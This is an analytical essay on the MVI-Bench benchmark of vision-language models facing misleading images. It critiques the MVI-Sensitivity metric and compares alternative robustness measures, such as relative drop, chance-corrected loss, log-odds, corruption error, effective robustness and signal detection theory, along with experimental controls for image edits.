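Mirrors caused by far the largest losses. LLaVA-OneVision-7B, Molmo-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B had MVI-Sensitivity scores above 70%, and InternVL3-2B scored 70%. These four models got 81–88% of the normal images right but only 21–26% of those with reflections, about chance level. They were not necessarily guessing, because a model that is misled by the reflection in three quarters of the pairs and gets the rest right would have the same accuracy.

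Models also differed widely on mirrors. GPT-5 Chat's accuracy fell only from 85.6% to 70.2%, so the images contain enough information for a model to do much better than the small models did. The models differed far less on illusions. InternVL3 got 49–52% of the misleading illusion images right at all three sizes, from 2 to 78 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues suggest that training data contain few illusions, but they did not test this.

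A model's overall score can hide a strength in one category. Molmo-7B came last overall, but it had the lowest sensitivity of any open model on occlusion (22.7%). It also got 48.6% of the misleading occlusion images right, the same as the two best open models in that category, which are both about ten times its size. Its low sensitivity was therefore not just due to poor accuracy on the normal images.

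### The human baseline

The four high-school and university students each answered all 1,248 questions in random order. Going over the five-second limit counted as a mistake. On average, they got 98.24% of the misleading images right and had an MVI-Sensitivity of 1.63%.

These two figures imply that they got 99.87% of the normal images right, or less than one mistake per person in 624 questions, which is remarkably few for people working under time pressure. They also saw both images of every pair, so some may have known what to look for from an earlier picture, while the models had no such help. Four participants are also too few to show how much people in general differ. Still, neither problem could plausibly explain most of the gap between 1.6% and the best model's 20.8%. The questions clearly don't require special knowledge or long study.

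### What is known about newer models

All 18 models were released in 2024 or 2025, the newest in August and September 2025. No MVI-Bench results appear to have been published for newer models, so the scores do not show how easily today's best models are misled.

The closest recent evidence comes from Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What Meets the Eye*. They collected 904 real-world images of scenes that look different from what they are, such as a mug of milk that seems upside down because the milk looks like its base. In August 2026 they reported results for several models released that year. Asked directly, Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 84% of the open-ended questions correctly, Claude Opus 4.7 68% and GPT-5.5 50%. On true-or-false questions, where guessing gives 50%, the same models scored 80%, 68% and 52%.

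At least some strong 2026 models therefore still have trouble with misleading scenes. But the images have no normal counterparts, so we can't calculate MVI-Sensitivity or tell how much of the difficulty comes from the misleading appearance. Gemini's lead also calls for some caution, because a related Gemini model drafted the questions and judged the open-ended answers. People revised the questions, though, and the judge agreed with human assessments over 93% of the time in a pilot test.

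### Better descriptions of the image

Chen and colleagues also wanted to know whether models fail because of poor perception or poor reasoning. To test the effect of better perception, they gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a detailed written description of each image along with the image and the question.

When Qwen wrote the description itself, its overall accuracy on misleading images stayed at 45.99%, but its accuracy on illusions rose by 10 points and its accuracy on materials fell by about 6. When GPT-4.1 wrote the descriptions, overall accuracy rose to 53.85%, higher than that of Qwen2.5-VL-32B without any description. Every category improved, by between 3 points (materials) and 14 points (illusions).

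The researchers take this as evidence that perception is an important limit, which seems reasonable. But the gain may come from GPT-4.1's reasoning as well as its vision. If GPT-4.1 writes "stools shaped like mushrooms", it has resolved the ambiguity before Qwen receives the description.

The paper also reports accuracy with the descriptions only for misleading images, so it's unclear how far they reduced MVI-Sensitivity. If accuracy on normal images stayed the same, Qwen's score fell from 44% to about 34%. If it rose as much as accuracy on misleading images, the score fell only to about 40%. In that case, the gain on misleading images could be a general improvement that has little to do with the cues.

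### More reasoning before the answer

The effect of reasoning was less consistent. Chen and colleagues took four models that answered directly and compared them with versions that first wrote out a long chain of reasoning.

| Without reasoning | With reasoning | Acc_m without | Acc_m with | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.08% | 63.14% | +11.06 |
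| GPT-5 Chat | GPT-5 Thinking | 63.78% | 64.42% | +0.64 |
| SAIL-VL2-8B | SAIL-VL2-8B | 49.19% | 48.08% | −1.11 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | QVQ-72B-Preview | 58.17% | 51.76% | −6.41 |

Only Gemini improved much. Its accuracy on mirrors rose from 37% to 63%, and on pictures of objects from 50% to 73%. GPT-5's gain amounted to four images out of 624, and its accuracy on mirrors fell from 70% to 58%. For GPT-5 and Qwen, the reasoning version is a separately released model, so other differences in training may account for some of the change.

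The two open models did worse mainly on object-recognition tasks. SAIL-VL2, for example, lost about 8 points on both look-alike objects and pictures of objects, but gained about as much on materials and mirrors. The researchers found that its reasoning sometimes departed from what the image showed. When asked to count the balloons in a girl's hand, it correctly answered six if it replied directly. When it reasoned first, it listed five colours from memory and concluded that there were five balloons.

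Chen and colleagues conclude that perception is still the main bottleneck, partly because Gemini with reasoning scored 0.64 points below GPT-5 Chat without reasoning. That comparison is weak evidence because the two models differ in many other ways. Reasoning raised Gemini's score by 11 points, which suggests that Gemini had often extracted enough information from the image to answer correctly but had not used it.

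They also compared versions of Qwen2.5-VL that have the same vision encoder but language models of different sizes. From the 3-billion-parameter version to the 72-billion one, accuracy on misleading images rose from 42% to 57% and MVI-Sensitivity fell from 45% to 32%. Most of the improvement came between 32 and 72 billion parameters. On mirrors, the 32-billion model did worse than the 7-billion one.

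Results from 2026 don't settle whether reasoning helps. In tests by Yang and colleagues, a medium amount of reasoning raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by about 7 points on true-or-false questions and 9 on open-ended ones. The highest setting helped less on both. Gemini 3.5 Flash did slightly worse on questions when it reasoned more. With more reasoning, it also scored 5.6 points lower on planning actions such as putting a straw into the mug, but that is a difference of only six tasks out of 107.

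### A net loss of right answers

The four outcomes show what MVI-Sensitivity counts. The difference between the two accuracies is b − c, so the score becomes:

MVI-Sensitivity = |b − c| / (a + b)

It is therefore a net loss, because pairs in c offset pairs in b. The overturn rate, b/(a + b), has the same denominator but ignores c. When b is larger than c, the relation between the two is simple:

MVI-Sensitivity = overturn rate − c / (a + b)

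The invented Model X has an overturn rate of 41% but an MVI-Sensitivity of 30/85, or 35%. Model Y has an overturn rate of about 10% and an MVI-Sensitivity of 4/72, or about 6%. Three unexpected successes remove almost half of Y's apparent sensitivity.

The published accuracies don't show how large this effect is for a real model. On occlusion, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 64 of the 105 normal images right and 58 of the misleading ones, for a score of 9.4%. It may have lost six right answers and gained none, or lost 26 and gained 20, since both give the same accuracies. At most, it lost 47 and gained 41, so the overturn rate could be anywhere from 9% to 73%. The upper end is unlikely for a model that does much better than chance, but the low score alone is consistent with a good deal of switching.

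### Does the cue affect half of Molmo's answers?

Molmo-7B's MVI-Sensitivity of 48.69% is its net loss of right answers on misleading images, as a share of its right answers on normal images. Chen and colleagues instead explain it as nearly half of all its responses being affected by misleading cues. The model's category results add up to 458 right answers on normal images and 235 on misleading ones. The net loss of 223 is 48.7% of the 458 right answers but only 35.7% of the 624 pairs.

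The 48.7% figure is a minimum for the share of right answers that became wrong. The number that did is 223 plus the number of pairs in c, where a wrong answer became right. Across the benchmark, about 4% of cases fall in c. If that also holds for Molmo, it would have about 25 such pairs and would have lost about 248 right answers, an overturn rate of 54%. About 273 pairs, or 44%, would then have switched between right and wrong. Some of its other answers may have changed from one wrong option to another, which accuracy doesn't detect.

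Molmo's score shows that it gave 49% fewer right answers on the misleading images than on the normal ones. At least 49% of its right answers therefore became wrong, though other differences between the images may have caused some of those errors.

### When accuracy goes up

The formula takes the absolute value of the change in accuracy, so an improvement also counts as sensitivity. A model scores 25% whether its accuracy falls from 60% to 45% or rises from 60% to 75%. Chen and colleagues describe a lower score as a sign of greater robustness, which makes no sense for a model that improved.

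This didn't affect the results, since accuracy fell for all 18 models in all six categories. But it could matter for a model that barely responds to the cues, or on a small set of images. Chance alone will make such a model's accuracies differ slightly, in either direction. These differences would tend to cancel out over many tests without the bars, but with them each difference adds to the average, so the model appears somewhat sensitive even if the cues have no effect. Leaving out the bars would solve both problems, because a negative score would then show an improvement.

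### How fine-grained the score is

Chen and colleagues say in their abstract that MVI-Sensitivity describes robustness "at a granular level". It does in the sense that each model gets a separate score for each category. GPT-4.1, for example, lost 8% of its right answers on pictures of objects and 34% on illusions, compared with 20.8% overall. This detail comes from the way the benchmark sorts its images, so plain accuracy can be split up in the same way.

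When accuracy falls in every category, the overall score is an average of the six category scores, weighted by the number of normal images the model got right in each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 95 normal images right in the resemblance category but 60 in the occlusion category, which has the same number of pairs. Resemblance therefore counts over one and a half times as much towards the model's overall score. The weights differ from model to model, so two models with identical scores in every category could have different overall scores.

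The formula doesn't work below the level of a category. For a single pair, Acc_n and Acc_m can each be only 0 or 1. The score is 0 if the model gets both images right and 1 if it gets only the normal one right. If it gets the normal image wrong, the score is undefined because the formula divides by zero. MVI-Sensitivity therefore can't show which images mislead a model most, or distinguish a near miss from a confident mistake.

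Researchers who run a model on MVI-Bench can get more detail by recording all four outcomes. A public copy of the dataset by Chen and colleagues lists the question, options, right answer, category and type (normal or misleading) for each of the 1,248 images. It has no field that links the two images in a pair, so users first have to match them. The wording of the question may not be enough to do this if several pairs share the same question.

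## What the loss is divided by

Molmo-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B each got 51 of 105 right (48.57%) on MVI-Bench's misleading occlusion images, in which one object hides part of another. On the normal images, Molmo got 66 right (62.86%) and Qwen got 85 (80.95%). Molmo's MVI-Sensitivity is only 22.7% and Qwen's is 40.0%, so Molmo counts as much more robust by this score, even though Qwen did better on the normal images and just as well on the misleading ones.

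GPT-5 Chat's overall result is a milder case of the same thing, with the highest accuracy on misleading images but not the best MVI-Sensitivity.

Researchers have expressed a loss of accuracy in several other ways. Qwen does not rank ahead of Molmo on occlusion under any of these measures, but the size of the gap depends on the measure, and each is based on a different assumption about how an equally robust model would behave.

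### Percentage points and shares

The simplest measure is the drop in accuracy in percentage points, Acc_n − Acc_m, which is 14.3 points for Molmo and 32.4 for Qwen. This measure can understate how easily a cue misleads a weak model, because a model with 30% accuracy on normal images can't drop by more than 30 points.

Dividing by Acc_n corrects for this, because a model that loses all its right answers then has a loss of 100%, whatever its starting accuracy. The division makes sense if a cue overturns the same share of right answers in any two equally robust models. It also narrows the gap between Molmo and Qwen a little, since Qwen's loss is 2.3 times Molmo's in percentage points but 1.8 times Molmo's as a share of right answers.

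A relative drop doesn't show how accurate the model is, though. In *RemoteShield*, Min, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked models about satellite images, then added cloud and fog to the images and reworded the questions. GeoPix's accuracy fell from 62.8% to 54.5% and EarthDial's from 92.8% to 80.0%. The relative drops are nearly identical, at 13.2% and 13.9%, but EarthDial was still 25 points more accurate on the altered inputs.

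The relative drop can mislead someone choosing between two methods, because the method with the larger drop may still be more accurate on distorted images. In *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025), Xu, Wang and colleagues compared models that answer directly with the same models when they first crop the most relevant part of the image. Across 96 combinations of model, dataset and distortion, cropping led to a larger relative drop in 70 but higher accuracy on the distorted images in 79.

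Small denominators also make the relative drop erratic. One model, when answering directly, got only 9% of questions about scanned receipts right. Warping the images happened to raise this to 17%, which counts as a relative drop of −88.9%. That one result lowers the average relative drop over all 96 direct-answer settings by about one percentage point.

### Easy pairs in the denominator

The denominator depends on the benchmark as well as the model. Chen and colleagues ran InternVL3-2B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B on a larger version of MVI-Bench and randomly removed some of the pairs that both models got right on both images. This removed about 165 pairs, reducing the set from 1,578 items to 1,248.

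Both models are also among the 18 in the results. InternVL3-2B answered correctly on 472 normal images and 247 misleading ones, a net loss of 225 and an MVI-Sensitivity of 47.7%. If the 165 pairs were put back in the set, the net loss would still be 225, but the model would have 637 correct answers on normal images. Its MVI-Sensitivity would fall to 35.3%, and its drop in accuracy would shrink from 36 points to 29.

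Removing easy pairs is reasonable because they do little to distinguish the models, but a score of 47.7% then applies only to this set of pairs. The effect on the other 16 models' scores depends on how many of the removed pairs they would have got right.

### Subtracting chance and comparing odds

With four options, some right answers on normal images are lucky guesses, which a cue can hardly take away. A chance-corrected loss leaves them out of the denominator:

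Chance-corrected loss = (Acc_n − Acc_m) / (Acc_n − 25%)

If a model either knows the answer or picks one of the four options at random, then Molmo knew the answer for about 50% of the normal occlusion images and 31% of the misleading ones, a relative loss of 38%.

Another approach uses odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. Qwen's odds fell from 85 to 20 on the normal images to 51 to 54 on the misleading ones, a 4.5-fold decrease. Molmo's fell from 66 to 39 to the same 51 to 54, a 1.8-fold decrease. The difference in log-odds is the natural logarithm of this ratio:

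Log-odds loss = ln(Acc_n / (1 − Acc_n)) − ln(Acc_m / (1 − Acc_m))

An advantage of log-odds is that the loss is the same size whether one counts right answers or mistakes. The relative drop depends on which is counted. EarthDial and GeoPix lost similar shares of their right answers, but EarthDial's mistakes nearly tripled, from 7% to 20%, while GeoPix's rose from 37% to 46%.

The last column of this table gives the score Qwen would have needed on the misleading images to count as exactly as robust as Molmo.

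| Measure | Molmo-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Score Qwen would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in points | 14.3 | 32.4 | 66.7% |
| Relative drop | 22.7% | 40.0% | 62.6% |
| Chance-corrected loss | 37.7% | 57.9% | 59.8% |
| Log-odds loss | 0.58 | 1.50 | 70.3% |

Qwen scored 48.6%, far below all four. The choice of formula matters little for this pair, but it can decide the order when two models are closer. On mirrors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 73.1% to 29.8% and SAIL-VL2-8B from 92.3% to 39.4%. Claude lost less in points (43 against 53) and in log-odds (1.86 against 2.91), but SAIL lost less in relative terms (57% against 59%) and after correcting for chance (79% against 90%). SAIL was also more accurate on both kinds of image, so ranking the two by points or log-odds alone would favor the less accurate model.

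Log-odds are also infinite at 0% and 100%, so the formula fails for the human participants in MVI-Bench, who made no mistakes on the normal images in most categories.

### Models at or below chance

A model that guesses at random appears perfectly robust when measured by drop in points, relative drop or log-odds loss, because all three are about zero. Its chance-corrected loss is zero divided by zero, so it gets no score instead of a good one.

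Models that score slightly above chance are a more common problem. Pathak, Marjit and colleagues (2025), in *LR0.FM*, give the example of a classifier that had to choose between 100 types of aircraft. Its accuracy fell from 2.7% on sharp images to 1%, the chance level, on very coarse ones. By the usual formula it kept 37% of its accuracy, one of the highest figures in their comparison, even though it did no better than guessing on the coarse images. They considered counting only the images that a model had classified correctly at full resolution, which would amount to an overturn rate, but thought it impractical for datasets with millions of images.

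Their solution multiplies the share of accuracy kept by a factor that depends on how far the model's normal accuracy is above chance:

Corrected robustness = (Acc_m / Acc_n) × (1 − e^(−200 × (Acc_n − chance)²))

For the aircraft classifier, the factor is about 0.06, which reduces the 37% to 2%. For Molmo on occlusion, it is almost exactly 1, so the score barely changes. The correction therefore mainly lowers the scores of models near chance. They score nearly zero, the same as a model that collapses completely, although a blank score would be more accurate for a model with almost no ability to lose.

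Misleading images can also push a model below chance, where the chance-corrected formula fails because it gives a loss above 100%. Molmo's accuracy on mirrors fell from 80.77% to 21.15%, a drop of 59.6 points. Its normal accuracy was only 55.8 points above the 25% expected by chance, so its chance-corrected loss is 107%. The loss is 103% for both LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

The chance-corrected formula assumes that a model guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer. But misleading images can push accuracy below chance, and a model that always picked the wrong option suggested by the cue would score 0%. Zero is therefore a more sensible floor than chance for these images, which is an argument for using the plain relative drop.

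By contrast, when a model can answer from the question's wording, its floor may be well above chance. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sets the floor at the best score a fixed rule can get while ignoring the image. Half of the paper's pictures show chordates, the group that includes all vertebrates, so always answering "Chordata" gets 50% of the questions about an organism's phylum right. The 18 models tested averaged 72.5% on phylum and 54.5% on class, the next level down. But they covered slightly more of the distance from the floor to a perfect score on class (49%) than on phylum (45%).

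Saxena and colleagues measured each model's floor, which is its accuracy with the images removed. They divided the drop in accuracy by the visual gain, which is the model's accuracy with images minus this floor. A result of 100% means the distortion removed the entire benefit of having the image. This works well on MMBench, where the visual gain averaged 46.7 points. On MMMU-Pro, the gain averaged only 11.9 points, and the scores became unstable. Qwen3-VL-4B gained just 7.1 points from the MMMU-Pro images, so each point lost counts as 14%. Two distortions took its score above 100%. Its average score over all 133 distorted settings was −6.8%, although the distortions had raised its accuracy by only about half a point.

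### Dividing by another model's errors

An older solution takes the denominator from a different model. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, tested image classifiers on 15 kinds of distortion, such as fog and blur, each at five strengths. Some kinds are much harder than others, and in a plain average the hardest would dominate. For each kind, they therefore divided a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an early image classifier:

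Corruption error = model's errors on the distorted images / AlexNet's errors on the same images

This measures accuracy on distorted images without comparing it with accuracy on clean ones. To measure the loss itself, Hendrycks and Dietterich defined a relative corruption error, which divides the model's increase in errors from clean to distorted images by AlexNet's increase.

The two measures gave different results for newer networks. ResNet-50, which came after AlexNet, misclassified 23.9% of the clean images, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%, and its average corruption error was 76.7% of AlexNet's. But the average relative corruption error suggested that robustness itself had, if anything, got slightly worse from AlexNet to the ResNets. The newer networks made fewer mistakes on distorted images because they were better classifiers in general.

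Saxena and colleagues apply the first formula to vision-language models, using the model least accurate on clean images as the reference. In MVI-Bench, the reference would be Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which got 64 of the 105 misleading occlusion images wrong. Molmo and Qwen each got 54 wrong, so both have a corruption error of 84%. Under the relative version, Molmo scores 79% and Qwen 179%.

Within a single category, the reference model can't change the order of the others, because every model's score has the same denominator. The corruption error ranks models by Acc_m, and the relative version ranks them by the drop in points. The reference can affect the ranking only when scores are averaged over categories, because it sets each category's weight. Averaged over all six categories in MVI-Bench, GPT-5 Chat has a lower corruption error than GPT-4.1 (63.6% against 64.5%), and it also leads on plain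 accuracy.

The corruption error is also one of the few measures on which random guessing can't get a good score. A model that guessed at random would get about 75% of the misleading occlusion images wrong, which gives a corruption error of 123%.

### Distance from the trend

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, start from a case much like that of Molmo and Qwen. One model falls from 80% on a standard test to 75% on a harder one, and another falls from 90% to 76%. They would call the first model more robust, even though it does slightly worse on the harder test. They treat accuracy on the standard test as a confounder, because better models tend to do better on everything, and they think a measure of robustness should remove that effect.

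They tested 204 image classifiers and found that accuracy on the standard test predicted accuracy on several harder ones very well. A line fitted to the ordinary models explained 95% or more of the variation on three of the four new datasets. Effective robustness is a model's distance above or below this line:

Effective robustness = Acc_m − the accuracy expected from Acc_n

The expected accuracy comes from a straight-line fit on the log-odds scale. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) gives the formula, which converts Acc_n to log-odds, multiplies it by the slope, adds the intercept and converts the result back to a percentage.

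The same calculation on the occlusion results of all 18 models in MVI-Bench predicts an accuracy on the misleading images of 40.3% for Molmo and 46.3% for Qwen. Both scored 48.6%, so effective robustness is +8.3 points for Molmo and +2.3 for Qwen. Molmo is still ahead, but by much less than on the other measures, because a drop no longer counts against a model if similar models drop as much.

However, the line explains only about 4% of the differences between the models on misleading images, compared with about 30% over the whole benchmark, so subtracting its prediction does little more than subtract an average. GPT-4.1 comes out about 13 points above the overall trend and GPT-5 Chat about 10, but neither figure means much.

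Effective robustness also depends on which models are used for the baseline. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) fits separate lines for classifiers trained on ImageNet and on a large collection of captioned photographs, because a single trend does not describe both groups. The open and proprietary models in MVI-Bench also differ. When only the twelve open models are used as the baseline, effective robustness on occlusion rises to +13.9 points for Molmo and +5.4 for Qwen, although their answers are the same.

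Filtering can distort the trend further. Taori and colleagues included a set of photographs that its creators had chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored near chance on this set, while accuracy rose steeply among stronger models, so the trend bent sharply and took two lines to fit. MVI-Bench used milder filtering, which removed pairs that were easy for two small models. This could bend the trend in a similar way.

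Finally, a model can gain effective robustness by losing accuracy. On a test with neighbouring video frames, classifiers trained to resist adversarial perturbations were 6.7 points above the trend on average. But the versions of ResNet-50 trained this way scored 8.5 points lower on the difficult frames than the original. Taori and colleagues therefore ask for a second measure, the change in a model's accuracy on the harder test from before the special training to after it. They call it "relative robustness", a term that other papers use for the share of accuracy a model keeps.

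### Is the relative score independent of accuracy?

People sometimes justify using the relative drop by saying that it separates robustness from ability. In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) tested models that find and label objects in photographs, and measured the share of their detection score that remained after various distortions. They describe this share as "independent of absolute performance" and therefore suitable for comparing models and datasets. In the same paragraph, they report that the share rose roughly linearly with the models' accuracy.

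The formula doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, so a model that falls from 80 to 40 gets the same result as one that falls from 40 to 20. Good models can still be more robust in practice. On heavily pixelated images, the smallest YOLO-World model fell from 37.5 to 5.3 and kept 14% of its score, while the largest GLEE model in one series fell from 62.0 to 52.8 and kept 85%. A better vision encoder may well improve both the original score and the share a model keeps.

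A detector can also keep a larger share of its score despite scoring much lower on clean images. FIBER-B scored 49.5 on clean images and kept 62% of that after pixelation. After further training for a different task, it scored only 15.5 on clean images but kept 70%. Judging quality by the share kept would therefore favor the further-trained version, although its clean score was about two thirds lower.

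In MVI-Bench, the correlation between normal accuracy and MVI-Sensitivity across the 18 models is weak, at about −0.26, so more accurate models tend to be only slightly less sensitive. The occlusion example shows that there are exceptions to this trend. The formula can't guarantee that a relative score is independent of accuracy, so this needs to be checked for each benchmark.

### Worst cases and reporting both accuracies

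An average loss can hide a serious failure, whichever denominator is used. Saxena and colleagues report each model's largest drop across all 133 distorted settings, and the share of settings in which it loses more than a tenth of its normal accuracy. Qwen3-VL-30B lost only about 1.7 points on average on MMBench, but 29.4 points in the worst setting. They argue that a few harmful changes often account for most of the risk in real use. For example, a program that resizes images before passing them to the model could cause trouble every time it runs.

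The threshold of a tenth is relative to a model's normal accuracy, which affects comparisons between benchmarks. Gemma-3-12B lost more than a tenth of its accuracy in 8% of the settings on MMBench and 27% on MMMU-Pro, even though its worst drop was 32.1 points on MMBench and 9.9 on MMMU-Pro. This is because a tenth of its normal accuracy is 8.5 points on MMBench and 3.3 on MMMU-Pro.

Comparing models by their worst category can also change a close ranking. Both leading models in MVI-Bench lost the most on illusions, where GPT-5 Chat dropped 29 points and GPT-4.1 dropped 30. That puts GPT-5 Chat ahead, but only by one image out of 100. A maximum is based on less data than an average, so small differences are weak evidence.

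Saxena and colleagues use the worst cases to judge the risk of deploying a model, the corruption error to rank models, and the loss divided by visual gain to allow for answers that don't depend on the image. The last two measures ranked the models very differently on MMMU-Pro. Qwen3-VL-4B had the best score relative to its visual gain but nearly the highest corruption error, while InternVL3.5-8B had the second-worst score relative to visual gain and the third-lowest corruption error.

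*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes a simpler approach with models that control robots. It reports four numbers side by side: the success rate under normal conditions, the rate with disturbances such as blur or delayed commands, the difference in percentage points, and the second rate as a share of the first. Results for three of the seven models show why all four numbers are useful.

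| Model | Normal | Disturbed | Change in points | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogACT | 94.0% | 58.3% | −35.7 | 62.1% |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0% | 49.7% | −45.3 | 52.3% |
| UniVLA | 79.0% | 39.7% | −39.3 | 50.2% |

UniVLA lost fewer points than AVA-VLA but kept a smaller share of its original success rate, so which model is more robust depends on the measure of loss. AVA-VLA has the higher success rate both with and without disturbances. The two measures agree when CogACT is compared with AVA-VLA, because the models start almost level and CogACT does better on every measure that involves disturbances. *LIBERO-MOR* explains that success rates are reported as well because they show how good a model is, which the share kept does not.

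The same layout would suit MVI-Bench. A reader who expects misleading images and wants correct answers needs only Acc_m, on which Molmo and Qwen are tied. Judging how much the misleading images reduce performance also requires the loss, which is much larger for Qwen. Acc_n and Acc_m are enough to calculate every measure that doesn't require an image-free test or results for other models.

### Yes-or-no questions and the habit of saying yes

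Questions with only two answers raise a further problem, because a model may prefer one of them. If half the right answers are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%. According to *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026), vision-language models are biased towards "yes" on a wide range of such tasks.

Signal detection theory separates this habit from the ability to tell two kinds of image apart. It assumes that each image gives the model a certain amount of evidence for "yes", and that the model answers "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. The calculation needs two numbers. The hit rate, H, is the share of "yes" answers when "yes" is right, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of "yes" answers when "no" is right. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out, they give a measure of discrimination, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"),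 and a measure of bias, the criterion c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means the model can't tell the two kinds of image apart. A negative c means the model leans towards "yes", and a positive c means it leans towards "no".

Suppose the question is "Is there a real dog in the room?" and half of 200 photographs contain one. An editor adds a poster of a dog to every photograph, which doesn't change any of the correct answers. Here are invented results for two models that perform equally well before the edit.

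| | "Yes" with a real dog | "Yes" without one | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models, no poster | 84% | 16% | 84% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Model P, with poster | 98% | 50% | 74% | 2.1 | −1.0 |
| Model Q, with poster | 74% | 26% | 74% | 1.3 | 0 |

Both models lose 10 points, or 12% of their right answers, so every measure based on accuracy gives them the same score. But P can still tell the rooms apart as well as before. With the poster, the calculation for P is z(98%) − z(50%) = 2.05 − 0 = 2.05. The poster has only made P more likely to answer "yes", and a stricter threshold would recover the lost accuracy. Q has no such bias, but it has become worse at telling real dogs from pictures of dogs, and changing the threshold would not fix that.

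P's errors still matter, because the poster now makes it report a dog in half the rooms that have none. The two numbers show what kind of failure the cue produces, which could help in choosing a remedy.

Rayeed and colleagues used d′ and c to test whether models can recognise individual animals. They showed the models two photographs, of zebras or leopards for example, and asked whether both were of the same individual. With randomly chosen pairs, Qwen2.5-VL-3B had a higher d′ than Molmo2-8B (0.66 against 0.49) but a lower accuracy (55.9% against 57.8%). A strong preference for one answer can lower a model's accuracy and so hide some of its ability to tell individuals apart.

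They also made misleading pairs, in which different animals looked as alike as possible and photographs of the same animal looked as different as possible. On these, 17 of the 18 models had a negative d′, as low as −0.93, meaning that they answered "same" more often for different animals than for the same one. This is the yes-or-no counterpart of Molmo falling below chance on mirrors. Nearly all the models were biased towards "yes", more so as the pairs became harder. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) found the same pattern in questions about whether an object is in a picture. "Yes" answers generally became more common as the questions got harder, and they were common even when the models received no image.

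The bias also depends on the wording of the prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026) asked language models to judge whether texts were written by AI, and told them that either 20% or 80% of the texts were. In the 14 comparisons where the models didn't give the same answer for almost every text, the stated share reliably changed the criterion in all 14 but d′ in only three. If two benchmarks word their yes-or-no questions differently, part of the difference between their results may come from the wording.

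A test can separate discrimination from bias only if "yes" is the right answer for some of its misleading images and "no" is right for others. If every poster appeared in a room without a dog, the edited photographs would give no hit rate, and models P and Q would differ only in how often they wrongly answered "yes". Rates of 0% and 100% also need a small adjustment, because z is infinite at those values. Rayeed and colleagues make one before calculating d′.

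## Separating the misleading cue from the edit itself

Suppose an editor adds a poster of a dog to a photograph of a room, and a model that had correctly said there was no dog now says there is one. The poster may have misled the model, but the editing software may also have left traces that affected the answer, or the extra object may have made the picture harder to interpret. The model's answer might even have changed if it had been shown the original photograph again. Flip rates and accuracy losses combine the effects of all these causes, whichever denominator is used.

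### What each control rules out

The simplest control is to send the same photograph twice, so that any changed answers must come from the model's instability. A placebo edit uses the same software but changes nothing relevant, such as by redrawing a patch of bare wall. A matched control makes a comparable change without the misleading cue, such as adding a poster of a mountain. Here are invented results for a model that sees each photograph first unedited and then as described.

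| Second image | Answers changed | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| The same photograph | 3% | Instability |
| A patch of wall redrawn | 5% | Instability or editing traces |
| A poster of a mountain | 8% | Instability, editing traces or a more crowded picture |
| A poster of a dog | 20% | Any of these, or the dog |

The dog accounts for about 12 percentage points, not 20. This subtraction assumes that the causes have additive effects, which is roughly true when the rates are low.

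Some researchers make the two images of a pair more alike from the start. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, the ordinary images come from the same image generator as the altered ones and go through the same checks, so both carry similar traces of generation. The models also answer similar questions about abstract shapes. These questions have no familiar answer, so the results show how hard the visual task is by itself.

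*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes an automatic check of the edits. A program marks the region that an edit should affect, aligns the two images and measures how many pixels changed inside and outside that region. An edit passes only if enough pixels changed inside the region and few changed outside it. This check can catch edits that redraw the whole scene, but not those that leave an odd texture inside the marked region.

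MVI-Bench has no placebo edits or matched controls, so nobody knows how much of its accuracy loss comes from the cues, or whether MVI-Sensitivity is too large or too small. Only normal images were edited, so any harm from editing traces lowers Acc_n and makes MVI-Sensitivity too small. But removing the cue may also simplify the picture, which would make MVI-Sensitivity too large.

### Answers that change without an edit

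At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most probable next token, which should make its answers repeatable, but answers from models that run on a company's servers still vary. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, asked models whether 198 portraits were real photographs or AI-generated. Fifteen days later, they sent four of the models the same prompts again. They also measured how many answers changed when they replaced the labelled example portraits at the start of the prompt.

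| Model | Changed with the same prompt | Changed with new examples | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.1% | 11.4% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.6% | 14.4% | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 6.8% | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 2.0% | 6.9% | 4.9 |

With new examples, GPT-5.5 changed far more of its answers than Claude did. After subtracting the background rate, the new examples seem to have affected Claude about twice as much as GPT-5.5. The differences amount to only about five to ten portraits per model, and the companies may have altered their systems during the 15 days. Still, the comparison shows how a raw flip rate can put two models in the wrong order.

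The background rate can also depend on the prompt. In *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro assessed 43 video clips three times at temperature zero. Its verdict varied on 7 clips (16%) with the simplest prompt and on 16 (37%) with one of the more elaborate prompts. The sample is small, but a background rate measured with one prompt may not hold for another.

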